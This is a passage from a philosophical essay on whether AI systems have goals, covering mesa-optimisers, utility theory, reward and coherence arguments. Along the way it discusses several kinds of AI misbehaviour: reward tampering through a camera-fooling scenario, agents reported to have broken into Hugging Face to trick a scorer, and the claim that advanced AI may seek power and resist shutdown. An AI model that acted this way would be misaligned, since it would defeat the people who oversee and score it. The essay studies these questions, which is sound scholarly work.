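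Woodfield hoped to cover functions too, by treating all purposes as things that happen because they are in some way good. In *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology*, Nissen (2022) objects that "good" then means "desired" in the case of the keys but "beneficial" in the case of a heart. Nissen also denies that every goal is desired. These objections damage the unified theory more than the analysis of deliberate action. For the planner, though, calling a goal "desired" can mean little more than that it is stored where the search will read it.

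Another difficulty is that the physical states inside a system seem to cause its movements regardless of what those states mean. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, answered this by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A triggering cause is an event that an effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is what makes the trigger have that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

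Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Some state of its brain occurs when the light is on, and with training this state comes to trigger the press. Training links this state, rather than another, to pressing because it indicates that the light is on. What the state means therefore helps explain why it came to cause pressing.

*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports that many critics thought an earlier version of this account missed the point. They wanted to know how meaning matters on each occasion, whereas Dretske explained why one type of state causes one type of movement. The criticism seems fair for a single press, and is related to a more general argument that physical causes leave purposes with no causal role. But Dretske did answer a legitimate question about why the rat has this connection at all.

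His account fits beliefs better than goals. The rat's brain state means that the light is on partly because that state is correlated with the light being on. The 9 stored in the planner stands for square 9 because of how the search uses it. It need not be correlated with anything outside the planner, since the robot may be at square 7 and square 9 may be empty.

### Internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The planner qualifies because it searches through paths for one that ends at the stored target. Neither table qualifies, because neither searches, although the larger one also stores a target. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either,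 because its designer did the searching for a good shape.

Training a neural network is also a search, through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues coined the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained network that runs a search of its own. They call its objective the mesa-objective, which may differ from the objective used in training. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to search for red things instead.

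"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. If training had produced both the small table and the planner, they would have the same behavioural objective in the original maze, but only the planner would have a mesa-objective.

Hubinger and colleagues worried about systems that pursue a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assumed that search is enough to make an objective coherent. In a footnote they conceded that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. The 81-move table supports their doubt that search is necessary, because it consistently pursues any of nine targets without searching. Search matters more when conditions change in ways nobody has listed in advance, as when the builder makes a new opening.

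### The chess program and its queen

Dennett heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful, because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet Dennett reported that nothing in the program explicitly represented this idea. If the designer's description was true, a system can have an attitude without any inner state that represents what the attitude is about.

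Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, considers several ways in which such a program might work:

- It might follow a rule to bring out its highest-rated piece, which early in the game is usually the queen. It would then build the goal "deploy the queen" as it ran, so the goal would be explicit after all.
- It might consider its weakest pieces first and move on to the queen only if no other move scores well. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare early on, it will reach the queen too soon.
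- It might use poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit to draw the queen out. Cummins remarks that the goal is then really the opponent's.
- It might contain the instruction to deploy the queen early and simply execute it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it.

Cummins argues that a program can execute a rule without believing it. A belief has to be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence. He compares the third case to directions to his house that consist only of left and right turns and landmarks. To work out from them where the house is, someone has to follow them on the ground or on a map.

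This is a good reply to Dennett's example, because the different mechanisms lead to different predictions. If an opponent's mistake gave the second program a strong aggressive pawn move, it would probably leave its queen on its starting square. A program with the goal of getting its queen out would still have a reason to move it. Someone who knew only that the program "thinks it should get its queen out early" would not foresee this difference.

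Defenders of inner goals can also say that a goal may be spread over many parts, provided that they jointly play the right causal role. A related question arises for Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs and desires are inner states that have content and cause behaviour. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, asked where this view left someone who accepted such states but thought them too unlike ordinary beliefs and desires to vindicate common sense. A trained network might well have states of this kind.

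However, the reply needs a limit. The nine entries of the small table together bring the robot to square 3. If that were enough for them to represent square 3, every policy would contain its own goal, and we would learn nothing from looking inside a system that we could not learn from its behaviour. A reasonable limit is that it must be possible to change the goal without damaging the system's other abilities. The planner meets this condition because its map and search work equally well with any target. A goal spread over thousands of units in a network could also meet it, if changing their activity together redirected the whole system.

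### What would count as evidence

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers try to read attitudes such as beliefs and goals from a system's internal workings. The ideal result would be a "thought log". For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers does not require sentence-like representations inside the system, and he thinks even a thermostat can have a goal in a broad sense that does not require a mind.

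Reading concepts is not enough for such a log. If a network's activity involves "kill" and "humans", it could represent either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And if it represents a war, it might believe that one has begun or have the goal of starting one. Chalmers's discussion, together with the maze, suggests what researchers would need to find:

- The state should carry information about the goal. Researchers often test for information with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a network's internal activity. A probe on the planner should be able to read whether its target is 3 or 9.
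- The system should use the state. Changing it should redirect behaviour to the new target, including from starting points that researchers did not use to find it. Chalmers cites an experiment that made this kind of change to a network's representation of an Othello board.
- The state should act as a goal and not as a belief. If someone adds a false opening between 3 and 6 to the planner's map, the robot at square 6 will bump into the wall, but it will still be heading for 3. Changing the target changes where it is heading.
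- The ability should extend to related goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes a similar contrast between speakers of a language and tourists who have memorised a phrase from a book. A speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Similarly, a planner that can aim for square 3 can aim for square 8.

A system may state its goals in its written reasoning, but Chalmers warns that such reasoning is often incomplete or unfaithful to the process behind it. Failing to find a goal is weak evidence that there is none. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that even if we find many features represented as directions in a network's activity, the network may not represent everything this way.

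Chalmers thinks that current probes suit beliefs better than goals, partly because training a probe requires examples with known answers. Researchers who study an Othello network can check where the pieces are. They often have no such record of a trained agent's goal, and the reward is a poor substitute because the agent may have learned a different goal. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but a researcher who labelled its activity with that goal would have trained the probe on the wrong answer.

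## Utility: a description of choices or a quantity in the machine

Economists can see what people choose but not what they are aiming for, a problem like the one with the CoinRun agent. They usually summarise the choices with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred options have higher expected value. Some economists and philosophers think these numbers only summarise choices, while others think they measure something in the chooser's mind. The same dispute arises about machines, but engineers can inspect a machine's internal workings.

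### From preferences to numbers

Suppose a delivery robot's trips can end in three ways: the parcel arrives on time (A), arrives a day late (B) or gets lost (C). A lottery is an option that leads to outcomes with known probabilities, and *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z is the lottery that gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. X ≻ Y means that the robot prefers X to Y, and X ≽ Y means that it prefers X to Y or is indifferent between them.

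In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a utility function fits an agent's preferences if and only if they meet four conditions. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, states them in the essay *There are no coherence theorems*:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The robot can compare everything.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
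- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for any Z and any *p* between 0 and 1. Mixing the same thing into both options does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

The theorem says that these conditions hold exactly when we can find a function *u* such that

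X ≽ Y if and only if E[*u*(X)] ≥ E[*u*(Y)]

where E is the average weighted by probability. It is a representation theorem, a proof that we can describe preferences meeting certain conditions as maximising expected utility.

Sensible preferences can violate the conditions. A robot that puts safety first might rather be late than take any risk of injuring someone, however small. No mixture of "on time" and "injury" is then better than "late", which violates continuity. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) gives such lexicographic preferences, in which one consideration always outranks another, as an example of preferences that no utility function can capture.

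If the robot meets the conditions, we can construct its utility function from its choices. We set A at 1 and C at 0, then find the gamble between them that the robot treats as equivalent to B. If this is a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C, then *u*(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

We can also use this number to predict other choices. Suppose a new route has a 40 per cent chance of A, a 50 per cent chance of B and a 10 per cent chance of C. Independence allows us to replace B in this lottery with the gamble the robot likes equally well. The route is then as good as a 75 per cent chance of A (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7) and a 25 per cent chance of C. Its expected utility is 0.75, so the robot will prefer it to a delivery that is certain to be late.

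We chose 1 and 0 arbitrarily, and any function *a* × *u* + *b*, with *a* above 0, would work equally well. Multiplying by 100 and subtracting 20 gives 80 for A, 50 for B and −20 for C, and 50 is still 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × (−20). This is like changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit. It makes no sense to say that being on time is twice as good as being late, or that one robot gets more utility from it than another. But the ratios between differences are meaningful, since the step from C to B is always 7/3 of the step from B to A. Squaring the original numbers would keep the three outcomes in order but lower B to 0.49, and we would wrongly predict that the robot prefers a 60 per cent chance of A, with C otherwise, to B.

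Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but the statistician Leonard Savage (1954) derived them from preferences too. In Savage's framework, an agent chooses between acts, each of which has a consequence in every possible state of the world. For example, if a robot would rather receive a prize when it rains than when it is dry, it treats rain as more likely. With enough such comparisons, and further conditions on the preferences, Savage could construct a single probability function as well as a utility function.

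### Three programs with the same choices

The robot now has to choose between two routes. The bridge gets the parcel there on time, but if the bridge floods, the parcel is lost. The long road always gets it there a day late. Each morning a forecast gives the chance that the bridge will stay dry as 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent. Three programs could control the robot:

- A stored table lists "road" for the first three forecasts and "bridge" for the last.
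- An expected-utility program stores the utilities 1, 0.7 and 0. It multiplies each by its probability, adds the results and picks the route with the higher total.
- A third program uses a formula based on an example by the philosopher Lyle Zynda. Where the second program has a probability *p*, this one has *c* = 9*p* + 1, a number between 1 and 10. For each state of the bridge, it multiplies *c* by the utility of the outcome, subtracts that utility, and adds up the results.

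On a morning with an 80 per cent chance of a dry bridge, *c* is 8.2 for dry and 2.8 for flooded. The third program gives the bridge (8.2 × 1 − 1) + (2.8 × 0 − 0) = 7.2, and the road (8.2 × 0.7 − 0.7) + (2.8 × 0.7 − 0.7) = 6.3. The subtraction cancels the 1 added in *c*, so the program's totals are always nine times the expected utilities.

| Chance of a dry bridge | Expected utility (bridge, road) | Third program (bridge, road) | Choice of all three |
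|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2, 0.7 | 1.8, 6.3 | road |
| 40% | 0.4, 0.7 | 3.6, 6.3 | road |
| 60% | 0.6, 0.7 | 5.4, 6.3 | road |
| 80% | 0.8, 0.7 | 7.2, 6.3 | bridge |

The table differs from the other two programs just as the table of moves differed from the planner in the maze. If customers stop minding late parcels and an engineer raises the stored 0.7 to 0.9, the other two will take the road even at 80 per cent, but the table will not.

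It is harder to say whether the second and third programs differ in any way that matters. The third program's numbers are not probabilities, since certainty gets 10 but the two states add up to 11. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that they can still represent the same degrees of belief, and compares them to measurements of length. We usually add lengths, so planks of 2 and 3 metres make 5 metres. But we could write each length as a power of ten and multiply, so that 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. This changes only the notation. Similarly, Zynda's numbers convert one by one into probabilities, and his formula is the usual one rewritten to suit them.

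The paper does not extend this to every formula that gives the same order. For example, a fourth program might always treat a dry bridge and a flood as equally likely, and let the forecast change its utilities instead. If the forecast gave an 80 per cent chance of a dry bridge, the program would multiply the utility of each outcome by 1.6 if the bridge stays dry and by 0.4 if it floods. The totals would again be 0.8 for the bridge and 0.7 for the road, but the forecast would affect this program's utilities rather than its beliefs, as it does in the other programs. If another part of the robot used the stored probabilities to warn pedestrians about floods, the fourth program's warnings would ignore the forecast.

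### Summary or psychological quantity?

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that economists typically treat utilities as mere representations of preferences (the behaviourist reading), while philosophers typically treat them as psychologically real (the mentalist reading).

The best argument for the behaviourist reading comes from how we arrived at the number 0.7. We assigned it to a late parcel because the robot likes one as much as a particular gamble, so it would be circular to explain that preference by the parcel's utility of 0.7. *Decision Theory and Rationality* describes an operational reading on which utility is a measure of preference, and what an agent prefers is just what it chooses. The measure is still useful, because three numbers predict choices among infinitely many lotteries. It also applies equally to a person, a firm or a stored table,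 without any guesses about what happens inside them. Since several formulas fit the same choices, the choices give us no reason to think that one of the formulas describes the mind.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version of this view in 2008. They held that only choices should count as evidence for economic theories, and that theories that predict the same choices are equivalent. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, use pots as evidence for theories about how people lived.

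Dietrich and List also give a positive argument for mentalism. Our best theories of choice refer to things that play the role of beliefs and preferences. In any normal science, we provisionally accept that what our best theories refer to is real, as physicists do with electrons, unless we have an independent reason to doubt the theory. If economics is a normal science, we should do the same with preferences and beliefs. They think economic theories may simplify mental states as much as physical theories simplify planets, and they don't claim that utility is a quantity in the brain that neuroscientists could measure directly.

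They support this with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who is offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples explains both choices, since the guest could have had the small apple the first time. The guest may be following a rule of politeness or may want the host's approval. Either would explain both choices, but the two might lead to different behaviour if nobody were watching, and the guest could tell us which it was.

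I find this convincing about people, but it does not settle what is inside a machine. Expected-utility theory correctly predicts the stored table's output for all four forecasts, yet the table contains no utilities. A mentalist might say that something counts as a preference if it plays the role of motivating action. If that role only concerns which inputs lead to which outputs, the table plays it too. If it also concerns the steps in between, we have to look inside the machine. Dietrich and List's own advice, to look for further evidence when two theories fit the same choices, works here. A forecast of 75 per cent would distinguish the programs, because the table has no entry for it.

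Okasha thinks the choice of reading depends on our purpose. He prefers the mentalist reading for describing agents, but argues that we need the behaviourist one to say how they ought to choose. One reason to agree is that if utility measured the strength of desires, a cautious person could ask why it is rational to maximise the average rather than guard against the worst outcome. On the behaviourist reading, maximising expected utility just means having preferences that meet the conditions, so we only have to defend the conditions.

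### Four numbers inside and around a machine

Computer scientists use "utility", "value" and "reward" for several quantities, and only some of them affect what a finished machine does.

A traditional chess program scores a position with an evaluation function, which counts pieces (a pawn as 1, a rook as 5, a queen as 9) and adds terms for things like the safety of the king. The program looks several moves ahead, assumes that both sides will play for the best score they can get, and picks its move accordingly. The score stands in for the chance of winning. If checkmate lies just beyond the moves it examines, the program may win a queen and then be checkmated. The scores don't have to be utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. A chess program only compares them, so any change that keeps their order leaves its moves the same. A backgammon program averages its scores over rolls of the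 dice, so the distances between them also affect its moves.

A learned value estimate is a prediction of future reward:

value = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …]

Here *r*₁, *r*₂, ... are the rewards at each step from now on, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Unlike a utility, the estimate can be wrong, as the CoinRun critic's was when the coin moved. Some programs choose the action with the highest estimated value. In others, including the CoinRun agent, the estimates only guide training, so deleting the critic's output after training would not change how the agent moves.

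The training reward, such as the points for reaching the coin in CoinRun, comes from outside the network.

Finally, an observer can fit a utility function to a machine's choices after the machine has made them, as Brown and Young did with their agents in the maze and other researchers have done with language models. The fitted function may predict the machine's choices very well, but changing the function has no effect on the machine.

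| Quantity | What happens to the finished machine's choices if someone changes it |
|---|---|
| Evaluation function | They may change |
| Learned value estimate | They may change, but only if the program uses it to choose |
| Training reward | Nothing, unless training continues or the machine can observe the reward |
| Fitted utility | Nothing |

### Is reward what a trained agent pursues?

People often say that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner disputed this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner's argument starts from what reward does during training. In a simple method, the algorithm adjusts each weight after an action as follows:

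change in weight = step size × reward × (how much raising the weight would raise the log-probability of that action)

Reward determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces whatever the network has just done. The network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input or represent it. An agent could learn to pursue reward itself only if thoughts about reward had led it to rewarded actions, and by then training may already have given it other goals. The CoinRun agent fits this account well, since it ran past the coin even though the coin was the only thing that had ever earned it reward.

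Critics reply that more capable agents may be different. Some systems learn to predict rewards and use those predictions to plan their actions, so for them reward is much closer to a goal. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne go further in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Suppose a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past experience fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the state of the world and the hypothesis that it depends on the number the camera sees. An advanced agent that plans for reward could test this by putting a paper with a high number on it in front of the camera. If the second hypothesis is right, the agent has reason to keep the paper there. This argument assumes an agent that plans for reward, and Turner doubts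 that training will produce one.

A different criticism does not need that assumption. If an agent understands that something is scoring it, trying to get a high score will earn reward in every task, while pursuing any other goal will sometimes earn less, so training may favour the agent that aims for the score. METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face mainly wanted to learn how to trick the scorer, which suggests that something like this can happen. But a score that an agent has learned about is not the same as the reward in the training algorithm, and an agent might want a high score only because it wants to complete its task. Turner is right that reward does not automatically become a goal, but whether it does in a particular system is an empirical question.

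### Must capable agents maximise utility?

Another argument is meant to predict an agent's goals without looking at its training. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with tea, they pay to swap it for cocoa, then for coffee, then for tea again, and end up with the same drink and three pence less. Philosophers call this a money pump. It is a dominated strategy, which means that it does worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and does better in none.

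Some writers on AI safety have generalised from such cases. In Thornley's reconstruction, their argument has two premises. The first is that there are "coherence theorems", according to which agents are liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent them as maximising expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies. They conclude that we will be able to represent these systems as maximising expected utility. They typically also suggest that such systems will probably seek power and resources and resist being shut down.

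Even if the argument worked, it would show only that we can represent advanced systems this way. We can also represent the robot's stored table this way, so the argument would not show that an advanced system contains a utility function or uses one to choose.

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah objects to the last step, from maximising utility to pursuing goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that some utility function fits any behaviour, because it can rate whatever the agent did above everything else it might have done. Even aimless behaviour therefore maximises some utility function, so maximising one does not make a system goal-directed. Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but the claim in that title is weaker than the one Shah attacked,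 because a force towards goal-directed behaviour could exist even if coherence does not guarantee such behaviour.

Thornley disputes the first step instead, arguing that no theorem proves what the argument requires. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which involve bets, do, but they only constrain beliefs. The complete class theorem links avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

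Completeness rules out preferential gaps, in which an agent has no preference between two options but is not indifferent between them either. An agent can have such gaps even if it always has to choose something. Thornley distinguishes a gap from indifference by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar.

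An agent with such a gap seems open to exploitation. It might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this with a policy of never choosing something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This does not go against its preferences, because it does not prefer the egg to the album. Thornley shows that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four conditions in 2022, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness.

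Unlike a utility maximiser, an agent following this policy has to remember what it has turned down. This is a small burden for a capable machine, and the policy seems enough to show that an agent can avoid exploitation without complete preferences.

In the comments on Thornley's essay, Shah replied with a simple theorem about money pumps. If an agent puts a price on every switch between possible worlds, and nobody can make money by leading it through a circle of switches, then its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but denied that it was the kind the essay claims does not exist, because avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Shah acknowledged that putting a price on every switch assumes completeness. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious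 mistake. They also agreed that anyone who argues that AI is dangerous needs a separate reason to expect it to have goals. Shah thinks there are plausible reasons, including that developers often train AI systems on tasks graded by results, which could favour systems that care about outcomes.

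## Whether every system has a goal under some description

A stone wedged in a drainpipe slows the water. Nobody thinks it is trying to, but we can easily write a utility function that it maximises, by assigning 1 to exactly what the stone does and 0 to anything else. We can do the same for a thermostat, a person or a storm. The triviality problem is that if maximising some utility function were enough for having a goal, everything would have one.

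Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the recipe as a reward function. Let π(*s*) be the action that a system takes in situation *s*. Then:

*R*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*s*), and 0 otherwise

Suppose a system follows a policy π, and a reward function *R* gives the highest reward in each situation to the action π takes. Anything that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward will then do exactly what π does. A reward of 0 for everything also fits the system, but it can't be used to predict what the system will do, because every behaviour is optimal under it. Only one behaviour is optimal under *R*, but nobody can write *R* down without already knowing what the system does.

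### An environment that permits no departures

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which systems we can describe as having goals and beliefs if we may choose both freely. They represent a system by its policy, which may be random. An observer imagines an environment that stands for what the system believes about its surroundings and what it wants. This environment receives the system's actions, returns sensor readings and sometimes registers a success, which the system cannot detect. The goal is at least one success. The observer may ascribe these beliefs and this goal if no other policy has a better chance of success in the imagined environment, which need not resemble the real one.

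Every system fits some ascription of this kind, because if success is impossible, all policies are equally good, including random ones. McGregor and colleagues therefore also considered the stricter condition that the system's policy be the only best one. They proved that a policy meets this condition for some environment if and only if it is deterministic.

The proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) constructs such an environment for any deterministic policy:

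- At each step, the environment returns a random sensor reading and has a 3/4 chance of registering a success.
- It continues like this for as long as the system does exactly what the policy prescribes.
- After the first departure it changes permanently into a "doom" environment, in which success never happens.

A system that never departs from the policy has endless chances, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. A system that departs with its first action gets one chance and fails with probability 1/4. If it first departs with its third action, it gets three chances and fails with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. The risk of failure shrinks the later the system departs but never reaches zero, so every other policy is worse. The 3/4 chance of success at each step is arbitrary, but it has to be below 1. Otherwise success would be certain at the first step and the system could do anything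 afterwards.

Random policies cannot meet the stricter condition. Suppose a robot tosses a coin once to decide whether to go left or right. Its chance of success is the average of its chances if it always went left and if it always went right, so one of those two policies does at least as well as tossing the coin.

This argument can fail for systems with limited memory. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who has to leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot remember whether they have passed the first. If the driver turns off at each exit with probability *p*, the chance of success is (1 − *p*) × *p*, which is zero if the driver always or never turns off and highest when *p* is 1/2. The only optimal policy for a driver without memory is therefore a random one.

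A silly ascription to a system with no such limits can continue to make sense as the system receives new information. If the ascription fits at one step, we can always update it by Bayes' rule so that it fits at the next, provided we also suppose that the system has not yet succeeded. This supposition is reasonable because further effort matters only if the system has not succeeded. For example, someone who cannot find out whether a letter arrived should plan as if it did not.

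McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and see it as a challenge for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour, including Orseau, McGill and Legg. The challenge is real, but Orseau and colleagues considered only four goals in their calculation, one for each balloon, so they did not have to compare them with a doom environment. McGregor and colleagues also suspect that it will rarely if ever be useful to explain a real system's behaviour by a belief that it must act exactly as it does. Their theorem shows that fitting some goal is no evidence that a deterministic system has one. It allows some ascriptions to be much better than others, but provides no way to rank them.

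### Separating goals from errors

People often fail in systematic ways to get what they want, so an observer who wants to infer their goals has to infer their errors too. Armstrong and Mindermann split a person's policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, errors included. Any reward function fits any policy given a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

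An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and compared a realistic explanation with four others:

| Supposed goal | Supposed planner |
|---|---|
| Do exactly what the person does | Take the action with the highest reward |
| Nothing (zero reward for everything) | Ignore the goal and follow the person's policy |
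| Avoid doing what the person does | Take the action with the lowest reward |
| The opposite of the realistic goal | The realistic planner, reversed |

Any explanation that fits can be run to produce the person's policy, so none can be much simpler than that policy. The first three rows need only a few lines of code beyond the policy, so they are among the simplest explanations. The last row adds little more than two minus signs to the realistic explanation. For example, a man who drives to work every day may want to get there and plan competently, or want to stay away and plan as badly as possible, and simplicity gives no reason to prefer the first reading.

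The proof assumes a programming language in which operations like reversing a goal are short, but someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation had the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic explanation is more complex than the first three rows. It would have to record, for instance, how much the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. The problem of the reversed goal does not depend on this claim.

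Watching the person for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about one another's mistakes must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not learn from behaviour alone. An AI that tried to serve someone without these assumptions could not rule out a loss at least half as great as the worst possible one.

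A machine's internal structure may provide another source of evidence about its goal. The maze planner stores its target separately from its search procedure, so an engineer who inspects it can see which part is the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument concerns what we can infer from the moves.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle applies one description to a very wide range of systems. It treats a system that stays distinct from its surroundings as if it had a model of them and acted to keep its observations unsurprising. The surprise of an observation is −ln *p*, where *p* is its probability under the model. An observation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. Free energy is never less than surprise, so keeping it low keeps surprise low. A system can do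 this by changing its model or by changing the world. For example, a thermostat's goal of 20 degrees can be described as an expectation of 20 degrees, which makes a cold room surprising. Heating the room reduces the surprise.

McGregor and colleagues point out that supporters of the free energy principle have ascribed mental states to non-living systems since the earliest papers on it. Some biologists readily ascribe goals at every level, from single cells to whole animals. Others accept that the weather and evolution minimise free energy but deny that either has goals in the way people do. They ascribe such goals only to systems that model the future results of different possible actions, and therefore minimise expected as well as present free energy.

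If the free energy principle covers the weather, minimising free energy cannot distinguish an animal with a goal from a storm. The ability to plan distinguishes them, and we could describe that ability without mentioning free energy. Still, the principle is less permissive than the theorems about imagined environments. Its users infer beliefs from a system's internal states and relate them to its actual or typical surroundings, so they have no reason to ascribe a belief in doom to a thermostat.

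### Ruling out trivial goals

Orseau and colleagues suggested penalising complicated goals. This works well for systems like a Go program, whose goal is much simpler than its moves. But it barely penalises the stone in the pipe, whose goal of staying put is trivial.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result also limits this reply. If the penalty applies only to the goal, the zero function gets the smallest penalty, because the planner can contain the entire policy. If it applies to goal and planner together, reversing the goal adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty becomes useful once we assume how competently the system pursues its goal. Orseau and colleagues did this by assuming that an agent takes shortest routes with occasional mistakes.

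Another reply is to exclude a system's own actions from its possible goals, as MacDermott and colleagues do in their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness. They note that it would not be very insightful to measure how far a language model is directed towards the text it outputs. This removes the simplest trivial goals, but actions can sometimes be inferred from outcomes. The list of squares that a maze robot visits reveals every move it made, so the goal of producing exactly that list is just as trivial. An investigator has to exclude such records too, while keeping the outcomes the system is pursuing.

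*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This proposed test does not depend on how well a goal fits past behaviour. A stone may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it will not adapt if someone widens the pipe. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit will probably change them if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price.

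In their main example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. An experimenter can then change where the cheese usually is, or how the ice works:

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left |
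|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the last two rows, a mouse that wants cheese and has had enough trials to learn about the change will choose left, while a mouse with a fixed habit of choosing right will still go right. The test can also distinguish means from ends. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse goes, the ice should stop affecting the mouse's choice, which would show that the mouse's position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

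If the stone had the goal of blocking the pipe, changing what it takes to block the pipe should change what the stone does. A trivial goal, such as behaving as it does, is weaker because no change in the effects of the stone's behaviour could require the stone to do anything else.

The test also excludes thermostats. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, a thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and it responds to an open window only by following the same rule. Kenton and colleagues therefore deny that a thermostat is an agent by itself, but they do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. For the same reason, they generally count the training of a neural network as an agent but not the finished network, whose policy no longer changes. They consider it an important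 insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This fits the historical accounts of purpose, but it is less helpful to someone who has only the finished CoinRun agent and wants to know where it will go.

The test also cannot, by itself, distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants to avoid cheese but always chooses the worst plan for doing so, since both would adapt in the same way. Kenton and colleagues assume in their proofs that agents choose the best available policy, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann thought necessary.

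### Known goals and unknown beliefs

Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) set the triviality problem aside by assuming that an observer knows what a system is maximising. They also assume that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment, but that the observer does not know the system's internal model of how those effects come about.

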